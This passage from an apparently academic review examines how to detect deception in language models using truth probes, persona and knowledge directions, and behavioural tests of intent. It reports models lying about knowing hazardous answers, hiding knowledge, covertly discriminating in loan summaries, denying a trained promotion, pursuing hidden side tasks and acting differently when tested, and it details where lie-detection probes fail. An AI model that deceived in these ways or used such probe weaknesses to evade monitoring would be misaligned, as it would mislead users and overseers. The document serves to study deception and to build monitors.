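Harding's second condition, use, addresses this gap by requiring that the model use the information to perform its task. Removing the information should therefore make the model's output worse. Ablating one probe's direction can leave a signal for another probe to find, so Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe less certain. If a probe gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.95, its uncertainty is 0.29 bits, and an intervention that moves the probability to 0.5 raises this to 1 bit. A probe is plausible if it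 might resemble the way later layers read the activation. Harding provisionally limits plausible probes to linear ones no larger than they need to be. The intervention must also leave other information intact, or the output might get worse for an unrelated reason.

Her last condition is that misrepresentation must be possible. An activation misrepresents the input if it causes later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks. For example, a model might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because an activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher could change the activation to represent a noun and see whether the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

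If a truth probe reads "true" for a popular myth exactly when the model believes it, and changing the activation corrects the model's answer, the probe is tracking the model's view of the facts rather than the researcher's labels. The probe's mistakes are then evidence of what it measures, whereas in most brain decoding a mistake only lowers the decoder's score.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this account's misrepresentation condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which it argues a general theory should avoid. But a task-relative definition is useful for honesty probes, because a model may use a truth signal when it labels statements in a quiz but not when it reports to a manager. Researchers who intend to run a probe on the second task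 should therefore test whether the model uses the signal there.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief

A model could represent a statement as true without believing it in any useful sense. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling a representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

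The decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers. Otherwise, they couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. But researchers can test this only on settled facts, where true statements are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A probe could be detecting any of these properties, so high accuracy does not rule out confounds.

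The decoded beliefs should be **coherent**. If the decoded probability of a statement is 0.9, the probability of its negation should be about 0.1, and paraphrasing the statement should not change the value. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. The test also helps with confounds such as topic and style, because inserting "not" reverses the truth of a sentence while barely changing either. Coherence isn't sufficient, since a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe, rather than what the model believes, may also give fairly coherent results.

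**Uniformity** requires one decoding method to work across topics, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Brain decoders often failed outside the setting that produced their training data, and a probe for honesty has to work on questions whose answers its developers don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein call this standard pragmatic, because a model might track truth differently for each topic, but we could then hardly use its beliefs to monitor it. They accept that the evidence so far is somewhat unfavourable, because Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for statements with and without "not".

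The model should **use** the representation as an agent uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. This requires more than Harding's test for a grammatical property, where we know what the model should do with the information, because what a belief leads a system to do depends on its goals. A liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does.

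A probe that met all four standards would show what a model believes. Comparing those beliefs with what the model says could reveal statements it believes to be false, but not why it makes them.

### Truth probes and negation

In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, showed why accuracy is not enough. They rebuilt a truth probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell and applied it to LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. The probe classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

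A probe that ignored "not" altogether would have got only about 18 per cent right, so this one wasn't just ignoring the word. It had probably learned several features that accompany truth in simple sentences. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated scientific statements to only 53–60 per cent.

This criticism was fair to early probes but doesn't describe recent ones. Marks and Tegmark included negated statements in their data, and von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe that still worked under several harder confounds. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* identifies three flawed assumptions in earlier methods and proposes a probe with more than two classes, so it doesn't have to classify every statement as true or false.

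The alternatives to probes have improved too. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and that this worked even on lies the model had been trained to tell. The best method, asking a model trained for honesty, reached 0.88.

### Knowledge directions and persona directions

Al Zami and colleagues tried to separate what a model knows from how it speaks. They looked for two directions in activation space without using labelled lies.

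The persona direction comes from a model playing 12 deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and an expert posing as a novice, and 13 honest ones, including a fact-checker and a genuine novice. It is the model's average activation when playing the deceptive characters minus its average when playing the honest ones.

To find the knowledge direction, the researchers used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about private details no one had recorded. After each question they inserted a reply on the model's behalf, such as "I do not know the answer." This reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, and it cannot depend on the wording of the replies, which was the same for both.

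They tested the directions on a part of Liars' Bench in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests show that they know them. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of this kind. A rule that flagged every denial of knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The researchers therefore compared lies with honest denials that had the same wording (78 lies and 112 honest denials for Llama). As a baseline, they scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies.

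| Model | Best persona direction (AUROC) | Knowledge direction (AUROC) | 97.5th percentile of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beat the random directions clearly on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, but that test had only 34 lies, whose replies shared just an opening sentence. The persona directions clearly beat the random ones only on Mistral. On Llama they mostly responded to the words of a denial, whether or not the denial was true.

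Across five kinds of lie on Llama, however, the persona direction did better than the knowledge direction, with an average AUROC of 0.899 against 0.825. Neither would make a good alarm, because with thresholds set to flag 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset, the persona direction caught 47 per cent of the lies and the knowledge direction 21 per cent.

The results on Llama and Mistral fit the idea that a model lies when it represents one thing and says another, because the activations differ between lies and honest denials even though the words are the same. But the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the direction may be responding to the questions. Al Zami and colleagues accept that their result is consistent with the direction reading what the model knows but does not establish that it does. The direction also failed on a version of Mistral trained to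 hide its knowledge of the user's gender (AUROC 0.440).

In a small steering test, the researchers subtracted the knowledge direction from Llama's activations. The share of questions for which Llama denied knowing the answer rose from 5 to 70 per cent, yet it still gave those answers when asked for them. Random directions of the same size raised the share by at most 10 percentage points. If larger tests confirm this, the direction affects whether the model reports knowing an answer, but may not be the knowledge itself.

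Even firm evidence that what a model says conflicts with what it represents would not establish deception. A model playing the poisoner has this conflict but deceives nobody. It is also possible to mislead without such a conflict, as Bronston did in court.

### What would show intent

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals to explain what is missing. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. They call this conditioned deception, and they classify a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice the same way. A poker player who bluffs deceives tactically, choosing an action for its effect on what someone else believes.

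One instance of a behaviour may not show whether it is a learned response or a tactic. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, that suggests a learned response. A poker player, who bluffs as a tactic, would stop bluffing against an opponent who had seen the cards.

Smith and colleagues describe a language model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model when applicants of certain nationalities did well and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The summaries are consistent both with a plan to conceal its reasons and with an acquired habit of writing critically about some nationalities.

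To tell such explanations apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as the goal would require. Take the model trained to promote Bird Labs and deny doing so. A researcher could vary whether Bird Labs is still taking customers, and whether the customer has already seen proof of the promotion. In an idealised example, three explanations predict these rates of denial:

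| Explanation | Sale possible, customer unaware (%) | Sale possible, customer has proof (%) | No sale possible, customer unaware (%) | No sale possible, customer has proof (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit of denying | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Response to the chance of a sale | 80 | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Intention to mislead for a sale | 80 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Changing the incentive alone would not separate the last two explanations if every customer were unaware. What separates them is how much more the customer's ignorance matters when a sale is possible:

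(80 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 75 percentage points

For the other two explanations this figure is zero.

Training could in principle produce a habit that depends on both cues, so the researcher should also test the model where false statements would not work. If the model learns that an auditor will catch any false statement, and it switches to misleading truths or changes the subject, it is pursuing the same end in a new way, which a habit of denying would not explain. These tests assume that the model responds to each situation as if it were real, and a model that recognised a test might behave differently.

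A probe for intent would have to pass the same tests. Its score should be high for both the false denial and the misleading truth, and low when the customer already has proof. Suppressing the signal should reduce both kinds of deception. A high score on a single denial fits all three explanations.

### Intent without an internal state

Some philosophers would say that we can attribute intentions without finding any such signal. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that people successfully explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires long before anyone could look inside a brain. Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's preferences are consistent enough, we can reconstruct its beliefs and desires from them. On this view, a model intends to deceive if we can predict its behaviour better by assuming that intention than by assuming the alternatives.

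Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, because the models may not have preferences, do not plan far ahead, and cannot be paid for winning a bet. That objection was reasonable in 2024, but it is weaker for the agents that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied, which carried out hidden side tasks over many steps and so provided much more behaviour to interpret.

Someone who relies on prediction to justify assuming intent still needs most of the tests above. That assumption has to predict the model's behavior better than simpler ones, such as that the model says whatever its role requires, and one conversation rarely shows which predicts better.

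The two views would differ on a model that always behaved as if it intended to deceive but had a separate mechanism for each kind of situation. Interventions could show whether a model is like this. If a single state guides the deception, suppressing it in sales conversations should also stop the model from deceiving auditors, whereas separate mechanisms would have to be suppressed one by one. Separate mechanisms should also fail eventually in a situation unlike any in training, where a model with a real intention would adapt.

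If the model never failed, its behaviour would justify saying that it intended to deceive, at least for those who attribute intentions when doing so predicts behaviour. But a probe trained on its sales conversations could miss the same intention in other conversations, because there would be no common state for it to detect.
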